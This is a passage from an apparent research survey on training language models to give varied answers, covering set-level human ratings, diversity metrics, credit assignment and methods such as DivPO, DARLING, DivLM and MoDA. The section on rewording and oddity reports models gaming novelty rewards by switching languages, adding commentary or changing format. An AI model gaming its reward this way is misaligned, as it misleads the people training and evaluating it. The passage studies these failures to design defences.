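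Keeping disagreement is harder to justify when preferences are harmful, because some people may sincerely prefer a cruel joke. One reply is that majorities can also be wrong about harm. In Ali and colleagues' study, men saw less toxicity than women did, so a majority vote in a mostly male panel could override the women's toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating made the tuned models less toxic than majority voting did, so preserving minority views need not make a model more harmful.

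Another reply, from Halpern and colleagues, is to remove reward models that disagree with people too often. They prove that this can be done without adding much calibration error, but the guarantee only helps when people mostly agree. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of raters sided with the majority, so even the best single ranking must disagree with at least 37% of votes. For an ensemble with a calibration error of 0.01, the theorem's strictest definition counts a reward model as an outlier only if it disagrees with more than 2 × 0.37 + 3 × 0.1 = 104% of votes, which is impossible.

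Removing outliers also has the same drawback as screening raters for agreement, because it doesn't distinguish a rare sense of humour from a taste for cruelty. A separate safety score, as for creativity ratings, distinguishes them better, and the team could keep all the disagreement about the responses that pass. Ali and colleagues found that 20.8% of the responses that raters considered emotionally aware were also rated toxic, so raters need to judge the two qualities separately. The team would still have to decide how many objections are enough to reject a response. For contested political or moral questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer is often safer than one that mirrors public opinion.

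## Judging sets of responses instead of single ones

A set-level judgment is a rating of a whole set of responses, or a choice between two sets. It can record that people would rather hear two different jokes than the best joke twice. Collecting these judgments might therefore add variety even when every rater has the same favourite joke, a case where keeping all their votes on single jokes adds none.

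Scores for single responses can't express that preference. Suppose A and A′ are almost identical mugging puns and B is the cold brew joke. Raters who see them one at a time give A 4.0, A′ 3.9 and B 3.7. The same raters prefer the set {A, B} to {A, A′}. If a set were worth the sum of its members' scores, this choice would mean that

s(A) + s(B) > s(A) + s(A′), and therefore s(B) > s(A′)

But the raters scored A′ above B. Both judgments make sense, because A′ is a good joke that adds almost nothing for someone who has just read A. A set's score therefore needs a term for how its members relate to one another. Suppose this term is λ times the distance between the two jokes, and the distance is 0.6 for A and B but only 0.05 for A and A′. Then {A, B} scores higher than {A, A′} whenever λ is above about 0.36.

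All the responses in a set must answer the same prompt. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) explains that researchers traditionally measured diversity across single answers to many different prompts. A model could score well on that measure and still give every user the same answer to a given prompt.

### Collecting the judgments

A team could collect set-level preferences as follows.

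1. Two versions of a model, or one model under two instructions, each write five responses to the same prompt.
2. The software shows both sets side by side, in random order, and shuffles the responses within each set.
3. The rater picks the set that offers more useful variety, or declares a tie.
4. The team trains a set scorer, F, on these choices. It can use the Bradley-Terry formula with sets in place of responses, so that the chance of a rater preferring set S to set T depends only on F(S) − F(T).

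Including the word "useful" in the question keeps a set of five nonsensical responses from winning, but it also means that raters' answers partly reflect quality. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, found in pilot tests that people gave varied sets low diversity ratings when the writing was poor. They therefore had raters score the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when judging diversity. A team could also discard weak responses before building the sets.

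Larger sets reveal repetition more reliably. Suppose a model tells the mugging pun half the time and a fresh joke otherwise. Two responses include a repeated pun 25% of the time, and five do so 81% of the time. But Tevet and Berant's pilot raters struggled with sets of more than ten responses, and the limit is much lower when responses are long. Two sets of five 25-word jokes take about a minute to read. Two sets of six 1,000-word stories take 50 minutes at 240 words a minute, which would cost $12.50 per judgment at $15 an hour.

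Length can also bias the choice, since longer responses contain more different words. The sets should be about equally long, or the instructions should mention length. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) used a rating form on which people judged whether sentences were diverse for their length. They saw ten sets at once and scored each from 1 to 50, and only the differences between scores counted.

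Raters can also score one set at a time, which halves the reading. Tevet and Berant compared this with choosing between two sets and found neither method clearly better. They also had people rate the similarity of every pair of responses in a set, then averaged the ratings. This cost three times as much and tracked the known differences between sets less closely (a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.81). The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10 for five responses to 45 for ten.

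### How well people judge diversity

To test whether people can recognise different ideas, Tevet and Berant created sets of responses with known diversity. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible. Each worker then rephrased one of their responses five times, producing a second set with varied wording but only one idea. Ten other people rated each set from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of sets that each measure classified correctly at its best possible cut-off. Guessing would score 50%. Each row covers 200 sets.

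| Text | Average of ten people's ratings | Sentence embeddings | Share of distinct phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings for a short story | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| Replies to an online comment | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| Completions of a three-word prompt | 89% | 81% | 68% |

People did better than every automatic measure in the study, although embeddings came close on replies. Asking specifically about content instead of diversity in general made little difference. These results somewhat overstate how well raters would do in practice, because each set had either five different ideas or one, while two sets from tuned models will usually be closer in diversity. The results also average ratings from ten people. Individual raters are less dependable, judging by the three students who compared CreativeInstruct's stories and agreed only moderately about diversity. Tevet and Berant chose 200 sets with ten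 ratings each, the smallest numbers that gave stable results, so each test needs 2,000 ratings.

In another experiment, language models wrote the sets at different temperatures. The share of distinct phrases followed the temperature more closely (correlations of 0.76 to 0.91) than people's ratings did (0.69 to 0.81). Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the wording, as GPT-4o's near-identical replies to the procrastinating user also suggested. Temperature is therefore a questionable standard for marking human judgments right or wrong. *Beyond One Output* (2026) describes a study that used it this way. Under a time limit, 47 people chose the more diverse of two sets, and an answer counted as correct if the chosen set had the higher temperature. The temperatures differed by only 0.1, so someone who looked for different ideas could easily be marked wrong.

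### Which differences matter depends on the task

Differences among five responses are welcome when they are in the plots of requested stories, but not when they are in the total of a requested sum. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026; first appeared September 2025) builds a framework on this point. It sorts requests into eight types, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. For example, responses to a mathematics problem may use different methods but must reach the same answer.

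To test the definitions, 22 professional annotators each labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". Half of the annotators used a general definition of a meaningful difference, and half used the definition for that type of request. The majority votes of the two groups correlated at 0.90, so the framework mostly matches what people already notice. Three model judges then labelled the same pairs using the task-specific definitions. The table compares the judges with the annotators who used the general definition.

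| Type of request | What counts as different | Agreement between annotators | Model judges' correlation with the majority | Embedding distance's correlation with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The answer | 99% | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Encyclopedic question | The factual perspective | 85% | 0.76–0.87 | 0.79 |
| Creative writing | Plot, genre, tone and similar elements | 74% | 0.67–0.87 | 0.79 |
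| Advice or opinion | The viewpoint | 92% | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| All types tested | | 90% | 0.90–0.94 | 0.78 |

The model judges did better overall, but on creative writing, the type where variety matters most, two of the three did worse than embedding distance. People also agreed least about creative writing. Each type had only 15 pairs, so a few different labels could change its figures noticeably. The annotators judged pairs and never saw a whole set.

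Jain and colleagues then used the definitions to write instructions for generating responses. Five models each wrote five responses to 344 prompts, after either a general request for different responses or an instruction that named what should vary. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests produced two different answers on average. With the task-specific instruction, the three commercial models gave only one answer. For mathematics problems, this instruction produced two or three solution methods, while general requests produced little variety of method. It also produced more distinct responses to open-ended prompts.

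Model judges did all of this counting. The instruction for creative writing and the judges' definition both listed tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure, so the test partly measures whether the models followed the instruction. Jain and colleagues also report that the extra variety barely reduced quality when model judges graded responses against a checklist for each prompt. But they wanted the checklists to be broad enough to fit many good responses, so the judges could miss some loss of polish. The smaller open models lost more quality, perhaps because they identified the type of request correctly only about half the time.

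Human writing can show how much variety to expect. In *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (2023), creative writers produced five replies to each of several lines of conversation. Their replies to yes-or-no questions varied more than their replies to apologies, though the difference was statistically significant on only one of two measures. *NoveltyBench* (2025), the benchmark that counts a model's functionally different answers, includes answers from eight people to each of 100 prompts. A team could use data like this to set a target for each kind of prompt, instead of always rewarding the most varied set.

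### Formulas for scoring a set

Training involves far more sets than raters can read, so a team needs a score that software can calculate. The table applies three common formulas to sets of four jokes. A distance of 0 between two jokes means they are the same, and 1 is the maximum.

| Set | Mean pairwise distance | Distinct groups | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two jokes 0.9 apart, each told twice | 0.60 | 2 | 0 |
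| Four jokes, all 0.5 apart | 0.50 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Three jokes, all 0.5 apart, one told twice | 0.42 | 3 | 0 |

The mean pairwise distance is the average distance between all pairs of responses in a set. It can score a set of two very different jokes, each repeated once, higher than a set of four moderately different jokes, which is probably not what a user wants.

Counting distinct groups fixes that, but it requires deciding when two responses are the same. Jain and colleagues use a model to judge each pair, link the pairs that match, and count the separate groups of linked responses. A single response that matches members of two groups therefore merges them. If the judge matches response P with Q and Q with R, all three count as one group, even if it labeled P and R different.

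To compute the determinant, the software first fills a grid with the similarity of every pair of responses, taken here as 1 minus the distance. The determinant of this grid is the squared volume that the responses' feature vectors span, as *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. If two jokes are identical, their vectors point in the same direction and the volume is zero. The determinant therefore detects repetition very well, but it gives three different jokes and one repeat the same score of zero as four copies of one joke. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses determinants of this kind in training models to reason.

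A set scorer trained on raters' choices needs no fixed formula. It could learn that a river and a stream are the same metaphor for time, or that a repeated joke matters more in a set of three than in a set of ten. It could also learn a shortcut, such as favouring sets with more words, so the team would need to test it on sets of equal length that differ only in their ideas.

### Model judges that compare sets

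*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the diversity of responses from different versions of Qwen3-4B. The paper's training method finds the quality criteria that a model often misses, prompts it with those criteria, and trains it on the improved responses. For each of 32 creative-writing prompts, a DeepSeek model saw six responses from each of two versions and judged which set was more diverse, on a scale from −3 to +3. It also scored wording, organisation, viewpoint, tone and imagery separately. The researchers repeated every comparison in three random orders and cut each response off after 6,000 characters. A language model can read two such sets in seconds, while a person would need most of an hour to read them at full length.

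The researchers report a 5.8% gain in diversity over the original model. They converted the average margin to a score between 0 and 1 (one half plus a sixth of the margin), and 5.8% is the relative increase in that score. If the original model scored close to 0.5, the new one scored about 0.53, which corresponds to an average margin of 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 3.

Hou and colleagues also defined diversity narrowly in the judge's instructions. They told the judge not to require different plots or themes, because the prompt may already fix them. Six stories about the same pillow fort could therefore do well if each had its own voice and structure. They used these comparisons only to evaluate finished models, while the reward in training came from scoring responses one at a time.

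Looser instructions give the judge more room to decide what diversity means. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score two models' groups of responses from 0 to 1, averaging the scores across both orders. The instructions did not define diversity. In one comparison on school mathematics, the judge gave a model 0.2, citing both repeated phrases and a lack of varied strategies. By Jain and colleagues' definition, only the strategies should count.

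### Giving credit to one response

A language model learns from rewards for the responses it wrote, so a score for the whole set has to become a signal for each member. One way is to remove a response and measure how much the set's score drops:

credit for y = F(S) − F(S without y)

A response's credit is the set's mean pairwise distance minus what that mean would be without the response. In a set of two identical mugging puns and a cold brew joke 0.9 away from each, the mean pairwise distance is 0.60. Removing the cold brew joke lowers the mean to 0, so that joke's credit is 0.60. Removing one of the puns raises it to 0.90, so each pun's credit is −0.30. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) derives the general rule. With G responses, a response's credit is 2/(G − 2) times the difference found by subtracting the set's mean pairwise distance from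 the response's average distance to the others.

Incoherent text is far from everything else, so this rule would give it a high reward. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite text, avoids this by calculating removal credit only among responses that did the task correctly. If fewer than two responses did, none of them gets a diversity reward.

Credit by removal can also look unfair. If the score is the number of distinct jokes and two responses make the same pun, removing either one doesn't change the score, so both get zero even though the set needs one of them. Shapley values would give each pun half a point, because they average what a response adds over every order in which the set could be built. *CASI* (2026), which uses this kind of credit to train models that issue several search requests together, notes that for sets of four or more, the Shapley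 values generally can't be worked out from only the scores for single items, the full set and the set with one item removed. The number of subsets grows quickly, and eight responses already have 255 non-empty subsets.

For training, the credits only need to push the model towards better sets on average, even if they don't divide the reward fairly. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that a scaled form of removal credit does this. Recent systems for reasoning tasks assign credit in different ways. *SetPO* (2026) uses removal. *Poly-EPO* (2026) rules it out on the grounds that every member should share the set's reward equally, and *SPIRAL* (2026) credits a response with the average value of the sets it belongs to. Gao and colleagues show that Poly-EPO's method and their own estimate the same gradient, so the disagreement over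 removal matters less than it seems.

### Why a reward for difference spreads the answers out

Suppose K responses are equally good, and the model produces response i with probability π_i. A reward based on quality alone gives the model no reason to use more than one of them. Now add a reward of 1 whenever two independent draws are different. Its expected value is

1 − (π_1² + π_2² + … + π_K²)

Each probability equals 1/K plus a deviation, and the deviations add up to zero, so the sum of the squared probabilities equals 1/K plus the sum of the squared deviations. This sum is smallest when every deviation is zero, so a uniform policy gets the highest reward, 1 − 1/K. With three coffee jokes, the maximum is 67%. The base model in the earlier example was close, at 62%, and the tuned model with γ at 7 scored 6%.

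When the responses differ in quality, the best policy is no longer uniform. Gao and colleagues show that each response's probability should be proportional to how far its quality exceeds a threshold, with zero probability for responses below it. Suppose three jokes have qualities of 1, 0.9 and 0.4, and the reward for difference has a weight of 0.5. The model should tell the best joke 55% of the time, the second 45% and the weak one never. A moderate weight therefore adds variety among the good responses without making the model produce bad ones, as long as the quality scores are right.

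### Training on set scores

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, can cancel this reward without anyone noticing. It samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose it samples two different jokes that each have a quality of 0.8, and both get a bonus of 0.5 for being different. Both score 1.3, which is also the average, so GRPO reinforces neither. Two copies of one joke would both score 0.8 and also get no reinforcement, so the bonus has no effect.

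Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO keeps (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)) of the intended weight of such a bonus in a group of K responses. This fraction is a third for groups of four, three sevenths for groups of eight, and always less than half. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with K times the change in the group's average reward when that response is removed. In a group of two, removing one response leaves nothing to compare the other with, so they use an estimate from other responses in the batch.

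They tested both methods on Qwen3.5-9B, using 4,000 real user prompts. The reward used a design from an earlier method called DARLING, which multiplies each response's quality by a term that grows with the response's distance from the rest of the group. The table shows results on NoveltyBench. Utility adds up the quality of the new answers, giving less weight to later ones.

| | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
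|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

GRPO reduced variety even though the reward explicitly favored it. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. But Team-GRPO mostly preserved variety rather than adding it, barely raising the number of distinct answers above the starting model's 4.33. Its gain in utility came largely from better answers. Its first answers were slightly worse than GRPO's because it spreads probability over several responses.

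In that experiment, software produced every score. A reward model judged quality, embeddings measured distance, and an automatic classifier counted distinct answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also favoured Team-GRPO when it regrouped and rescored the answers to 100 of the prompts, but that check didn't use human judges either. A separate test relied more on human data, since the model had to reproduce the spread of real survey answers in different countries. With groups of two, GRPO moved the model towards the majority answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

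A scorer trained on raters' choices between sets could replace the distance formula in Team-GRPO, but it would require more computation. Pairwise distances can be reused after a response is removed, whereas a scorer that evaluates the whole set has to run again each time. A group of eight then needs nine scorings instead of one, because the scorer has to evaluate the full group and the group without each response. It also has to be as reliable on groups of seven as on groups of eight. A team that plans to use removal credit should therefore collect human judgments on sets of several sizes, including pairs where one set is the other minus one response.

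## Scoring a response's novelty against other outputs

A score for a whole set has to be divided among its members before a model can learn from it. A novelty score avoids that step because it belongs to a single response, although it depends on other outputs. An ordinary reward model reads the prompt x and the response y. A novelty-conditioned reward also takes a reference set M, which holds the outputs to compare the response with:

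reward(x, y, M) = quality(x, y) × novelty(y, M)

The simplest novelty score is the response's average distance from the responses in M. Suppose M holds four earlier coffee jokes, three of them mugging puns and one about a barista. A new mugging pun is 0.1 away from each old pun and 0.8 away from the barista joke, so its novelty is (3 × 0.1 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.275. The model now writes six responses: four near-identical mugging puns, the cold brew joke and an incoherent response.

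| | Quality | Novelty | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four puns | 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.25 | 1.18 |
| Cold brew joke | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.50 |
| Incoherent response | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

If the reward is quality alone, the group's average is 0.73, so GRPO makes the puns more likely and the cold brew joke slightly less likely. If the reward is quality multiplied by novelty, the average is 0.27, and only the cold brew joke scores above it. Adding the two scores has the same effect here, but the result depends on their weights. If novelty counts more than about 1.3 times as much as quality, the incoherent response scores higher than the puns. If it counts more than six times as much, the incoherent response also scores higher than the cold brew joke.

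### What to compare a response with

Most methods compare a response with the others in the same batch. This takes little extra compute because training already generates several responses per prompt, and the comparison always reflects the model's current outputs. But small groups miss some repetition. If a model tells the same joke in a fifth of its responses, a response with that joke has a 21% chance of being the only one in a group of eight to contain it, in which case it will look new.

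Comparing responses within a batch also measures only how far they are from each other, so a model can spread its answers around the same familiar idea. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, add a frozen reference set of eight responses per prompt from the starting model, and call the distance from it deviation. But a model can keep a high deviation score without varying its answers, for example by switching from always telling the mugging pun to always telling the cold brew joke. When the researchers rewarded both deviation and distance within the batch, enlarging the groups from 8 to 64 raised deviation from 25.6 to 33.5 on a 100-point scale, but the number of distinct answers in 64 attempts fell from 33.4 to 24.5.

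A memory of the model's past outputs would catch both habits. Albalak and colleagues propose this for evaluation but did not test it, and they point out that two systems would build up different memories, which would make them hard to compare. A memory might add little within one training run. If the run visits each prompt twice and generates eight responses each time, the second visit has only eight earlier outputs for comparison. The memory would have to cover several versions of a model, and for some requests it would eventually penalise every good answer. For example, if the request is to name a US state, no correct answer is new once all fifty have been given.

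Comparing a response with other models' outputs would help catch ideas that models across the industry repeat, such as the metaphor of time as a river. The responses that Jiang and colleagues collected from 25 models could serve as the reference set. Comparing it with human text would also catch jokes that are new to the model but familiar to its readers. Creative Preference Optimization does this on a small scale, since the responses it compares all come from people. However, a model can also score as more novel against human text by writing less like a person, without having better ideas.

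### Measuring the distance

Embedding distance and clusters of matching answers can score either a whole set or one response against a reference set. A learned judge can instead compare the responses and pick the most or least novel. Likelihood can measure novelty without an explicit reference set, because a model rarely generates responses to which it assigns a low probability.

Jain and colleagues also checked other measures against their annotators' labels. On creative writing, shared vocabulary had a correlation of 0.70 with the majority label and NoveltyBench's classifier had 0.66, both somewhat below embedding distance. Text compression, which treats responses as similar if they compress well together, had a correlation of only 0.19. The classifier's result is surprising because its developers trained it on human labels for this same question, but with only 15 pairs, the difference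 could easily be due to chance.

The question put to a model judge also matters. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked judges which of two stories was "more creative", without showing them a reference set, OLMo-2's judges slightly favoured the more predictable story and Zephyr's slightly favoured the less predictable one. Most of these preferences were too small to distinguish from zero.

### DivPO: choosing unusual winners

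DivPO, the method introduced in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses the standard DPO loss but changes which responses form a pair.

1. The model writes a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores each one.
2. A setting called ρ defines two groups. Responses within ρ per cent of the reward range from the top are eligible to win, and those within ρ per cent from the bottom are eligible to lose.
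3. The most novel of the eligible winners becomes the preferred response, and the least novel of the eligible losers becomes the rejected one.
4. Ordinary DPO trains on the pair.

With ρ at 0, this gives the usual pair of the best and worst responses, which in the coffee example are a pun and the incoherent response. With ρ at 30, any response above 0.66 can be chosen, because scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the cold brew joke replaces the pun. The puns are never rejected, because their scores are too high for the bottom group. So DivPO stops reinforcing good but common answers, and rejects common answers only when they are also poor.

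The first experiment asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Any correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so novelty alone decided most of the pairs. Before training, the number of different names, cities and occupations across 10,000 attempts averaged 24% of the number of correctly formatted answers. The figure was 9% after DPO with fresh responses at every step, and 54% after DivPO with fresh responses and a novelty score based on word frequency. If anything, this understates the gain, because only 46% of the original model's answers had the right format, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

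In a second experiment, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. For "The Eyes of the World", 11 of the DPO model's 16 lists included "witness", and together the lists contained 31 different words. DivPO's lists contained 58, with about the same average reward. Across the test titles, DivPO with ρ at 30 was 74.6% more diverse than DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower.

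This figure is for lists of keywords, though the paper's abstract calls it an increase in story diversity. When Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model write full paragraphs from the keywords, DivPO's advantage over DPO in distinct words was 15%. Likelihood was the best of their three novelty measures, raising the number of distinct words by 35% over the original model, compared with 16% for word frequency and 2% for a model judge. The keyword task may explain this result, because an improbable word in a list of five is a new idea, while in a story it may only be odd phrasing.

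### Weighting pairs by distance

Chung and colleagues (2025) keep the usual pairs but change how much each one counts. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) describes the method as adding deviation terms to DPO. In its simplest form the loss for a pair is

distance of the preferred response from the other preferred responses × −log σ(m)

where m has the same meaning as in Creative Preference Optimization. If the cold brew joke wins one pair with a distance of 0.8 and a pun wins another with 0.275, the first pair counts 2.9 times as much. The preference labels still decide who wins, so a pun that beats the cold brew joke goes on teaching the model to tell puns, just more weakly.

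Two later teams tested versions of this idea. Albalak and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning, multiplying a reward model's quality score by each response's average distance from the others in its group. In 64 attempts, Qwen3-8B gave 37.1 distinct answers instead of 18.1, while its quality fell from 90.5 to 87.5 out of 100.

In the second test, reported in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with the weighted DPO loss on their own data. The average distance between stories almost doubled, from 0.125 to 0.236, but the share of complete stories fell from 72.6% to 1.7%. Human evaluators rated the stories' quality 1.8 out of 5. A failure this severe may be due to the data or training settings as much as to the loss, so it is weak evidence against the method.

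### DARLING: multiplying quality by difference

DARLING, the reward that Gao and colleagues later used to test Team-GRPO, comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. For each response in a group of G,

reward = quality × (number of responses in other clusters) / (G − 1)

A classifier groups the responses into clusters. Suppose two of four programming jokes play on the double meaning of "bug", and each of the other two is unlike any other joke in the group. Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its quality score is multiplied by two thirds. The remaining two jokes keep their full scores.

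Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts. The table shows the number of distinct answers in ten attempts on NoveltyBench, the win rate on general instructions, and a rating for creative writing. The last two are based on the judgments of other models.

| | Distinct answers | Win rate | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
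| GRPO on quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |

DARLING kept the variety that GRPO lost and also scored higher on quality, perhaps because a model that tries more kinds of answer finds better ones. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, improved from 2.95 distinct answers to 4.26. Before training, it answered Amazon all four times it was asked where to shop for a wallet. After training, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy.

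Multiplying quality by diversity mattered less in DARLING than removing one step from standard GRPO. When the researchers put the two scores on the same scale and added them instead, the smaller model still gave 5.23 distinct answers. Standard GRPO divides each response's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, which magnifies trivial differences when all the rewards are close. With that division left in, DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

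Other teams have had less success with DARLING. Albalak and colleagues found that it raised the number of distinct answers Qwen3-8B gave in 64 attempts only from 18.1 to 20.5, and Gao and colleagues saw variety fall when they used a reward of this design with GRPO. Both teams were promoting rival methods, and they started from different models. Still, the results suggest that a team should measure variety before and after training on its own model.

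### Rewarding varied stories

In October 2026, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos published a study that replaced general distance with four features of fiction: genre, tone, style and names. Their method, DivLM, first continues training a base model on 18 million tokens of creative writing. It then restores most of the model's ability to follow instructions by adding back 60% of the difference between the original tuned and base weights. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning, with ten stories per prompt.

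A model judge assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three tones (humorous, sombre or neutral) and one of three styles (descriptive, action or dialogue). The reward favours an even mix. Ten stories divide most evenly among three tones as 4, 3 and 3. For a story whose tone appears c times, the basic score is

1 − (distance from c to the nearer of 3 and 4) / 6

If eight stories are sombre and two are humorous, each sombre story scores 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 and each humorous one scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. A small correction applies when too many tones have the same count.

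Names have no fixed list of categories, so the method counts overlaps:

name score = (1 − average share of the other stories that use each name)^5

A story with two names, one unique and the other used in four of the nine other stories, has an average overlap of 0.22 and scores 0.28. The fifth power sharply lowers the score for even modest repetition. A cap based on the original model's usual number of names discourages padding a story with characters.

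The diversity reward is the average of the four scores. A story receives it only if it passes at least two of three checks: it follows the prompt, it has an ending, and it contains no commentary about the writing. Severely flawed stories get −1.

Training raised the Llama model's average diversity reward from 0.38 to 0.71. Ten stories for the same prompt covered an average of 3.4 genres, up from 1.9. The average distance between stories, which the reward did not use, rose from 0.125 to 0.226, compared with 0.297 for human stories written for the same prompts. More than half of the gain in diversity reward came from continued training on fiction, but only 11% of stories were complete after that stage, a problem that reinforcement learning then fixed.

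Human evaluators also rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts. DivLM scored 3.9 out of 5 for diversity, against 3.0 for the weighted DPO model and 2.8 for a method that rewards the determinant of a set. Both DivLM and the determinant method scored 4.0 for quality. The human ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores, which measure the same property the reward trained for. But the evaluators did not rate the original model, so their ratings don't show how much training improved it.

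### Who decides what counts as novel

| Method | Compared with | Source of the novelty score | Source of the quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Other responses in the pool | Likelihood, word counts or a model judge | Format check or reward model |
| Weighted DPO | Other preferred responses | Embedding distance | Preference labels |
| DARLING | Other responses in the group | Classifier trained on human "same" or "different" labels | Reward model |
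| DivLM | Other stories in the group | Model judge's categories and counts of names | Model judge and automatic checks |

DARLING comes closest to learning novelty from people. Its classifier uses annotators' labels for pairs of responses, except in mathematics, where a language model supplied the labels. In DivLM, people only checked the judge's categories, agreeing with them 90% of the time and with each other 92% of the time.

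None of these four methods trains a reward model on direct human ratings of novelty with earlier outputs in view. To collect them, a team could show raters the kind of list of the model's common answers suggested earlier, and ask which of two new candidates adds more to it. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only one change:

P(A adds more than B, given M) = σ(n(A, M) − n(B, M))

Here n is a learned novelty score that takes the reference set as an input. The training data should show the same candidates with different reference lists. The cold brew joke, for example, adds a lot to a list of mugging puns but nothing to a list of cold brew jokes. Otherwise, the model could learn to score surreal jokes as novel whatever the list contains. At $15 an hour, having an annotator read a list of ten short jokes would cost about 25 cents, and one list can be used for several pairs of candidates.

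Labeling pairs of responses "same" or "different" has a practical advantage over these list-based ratings. Whether two jokes share an idea doesn't depend on what else the model has written, so a classifier trained on the labels can compare a response with any reference set. But the labels don't capture degree, so a new metaphor and a slightly altered one both count as different. A sensible plan would be to collect mostly pair labels and use the list-based ratings to test the resulting scores.

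### Rewording and oddity

Any automatic novelty score gives the model an incentive to look different in the easiest way. Li and colleagues tested a crude score, the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response. Model judges rated a model trained with this score about as highly as DARLING, but it gave only 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 for DARLING. In mathematics, models often raised the score by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty, and they ended up slightly less accurate than models trained without a diversity reward.

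Measures based on meaning are harder to game, though changes in format can still affect them. Albalak and colleagues asked models to describe the first thing a time traveller notices. The model trained on embedding distance answered in one terse line about neon advertising, and the DARLING model returned a long formatted list with invented statistics. Both models kept these styles across prompts, so some of their measured novelty came from style. A team could check for this by rewriting every response in one plain format before scoring.

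DivLM guards against this by using categories that specify what should vary. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded embedding distance instead, the stories moved just as far apart but varied less in style than the original model's. A model could still exploit the categories by adding a spaceship to the same plot so that it counts as science fiction. The categories would also need adjusting for requests that already specify a genre.

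The other common failure is rewarding responses just for being odd. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one model to answer under six numbered roles and rewards each answer for differing from the other five. When the researchers rewarded only difference, the model's accuracy under those roles collapsed. Accuracy also fell when they added the quality and difference scores together but weighted difference heavily.

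Their main defence is a quality gate that adapts to the prompt. A reward model scores five responses from the starting model, and a new response earns a novelty reward only if its score reaches

lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

where α here is a setting for strictness and has nothing to do with typicality bias. With reference scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α at 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. Responses below it still learn from their quality score. Separate penalties apply to excessive length, switching languages and leaking role labels.

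MoDA also measures the distance to the nearest other response instead of the average distance. In the coffee example, this lowers a new pun's novelty from 0.275 to 0.1, because one distant barista joke no longer offsets three near-copies.

These defences worked unevenly. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode off, the average distance between NoveltyBench answers rose from 0.22 to 0.47 and their quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47. With reasoning on, distance rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. When asked six times for a book that often appears on top book lists, the original model always named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. MoDA named six different books, but one was *The Night Fire*, a crime novel that few such lists would include. A reward model that mainly judges fluency may fail to penalise such answers.

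### Rewards that move, and what they cost

A response's ordinary quality score stays the same throughout training, but its novelty score changes as the model learns. Under DARLING's formula, if one response in a group of eight tells the cold brew joke and seven tell the pun, the cold brew joke has a novelty score of 7/7 and each pun has 1/7. If the group splits evenly, all eight have 4/7. If the cold brew joke takes over, the pun becomes the novel one. This pulls the model towards a mixture, as intended, but a large training step could move it from one joke to the other and back. Changes in average reward are also a poor measure of progress, since the scoring standard keeps changing.

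Precomputed novelty scores go out of date for the same reason. In the invented-person task, when DivPO used word frequency to measure novelty, diversity was 45% with pairs built once from the starting model and 54% with pairs rebuilt during training. When it used likelihood, the difference was under one percentage point. Scoring responses against both a frozen reference set and the current batch gives a team a fixed point for comparison while still penalising repetitive patterns that emerge during training.

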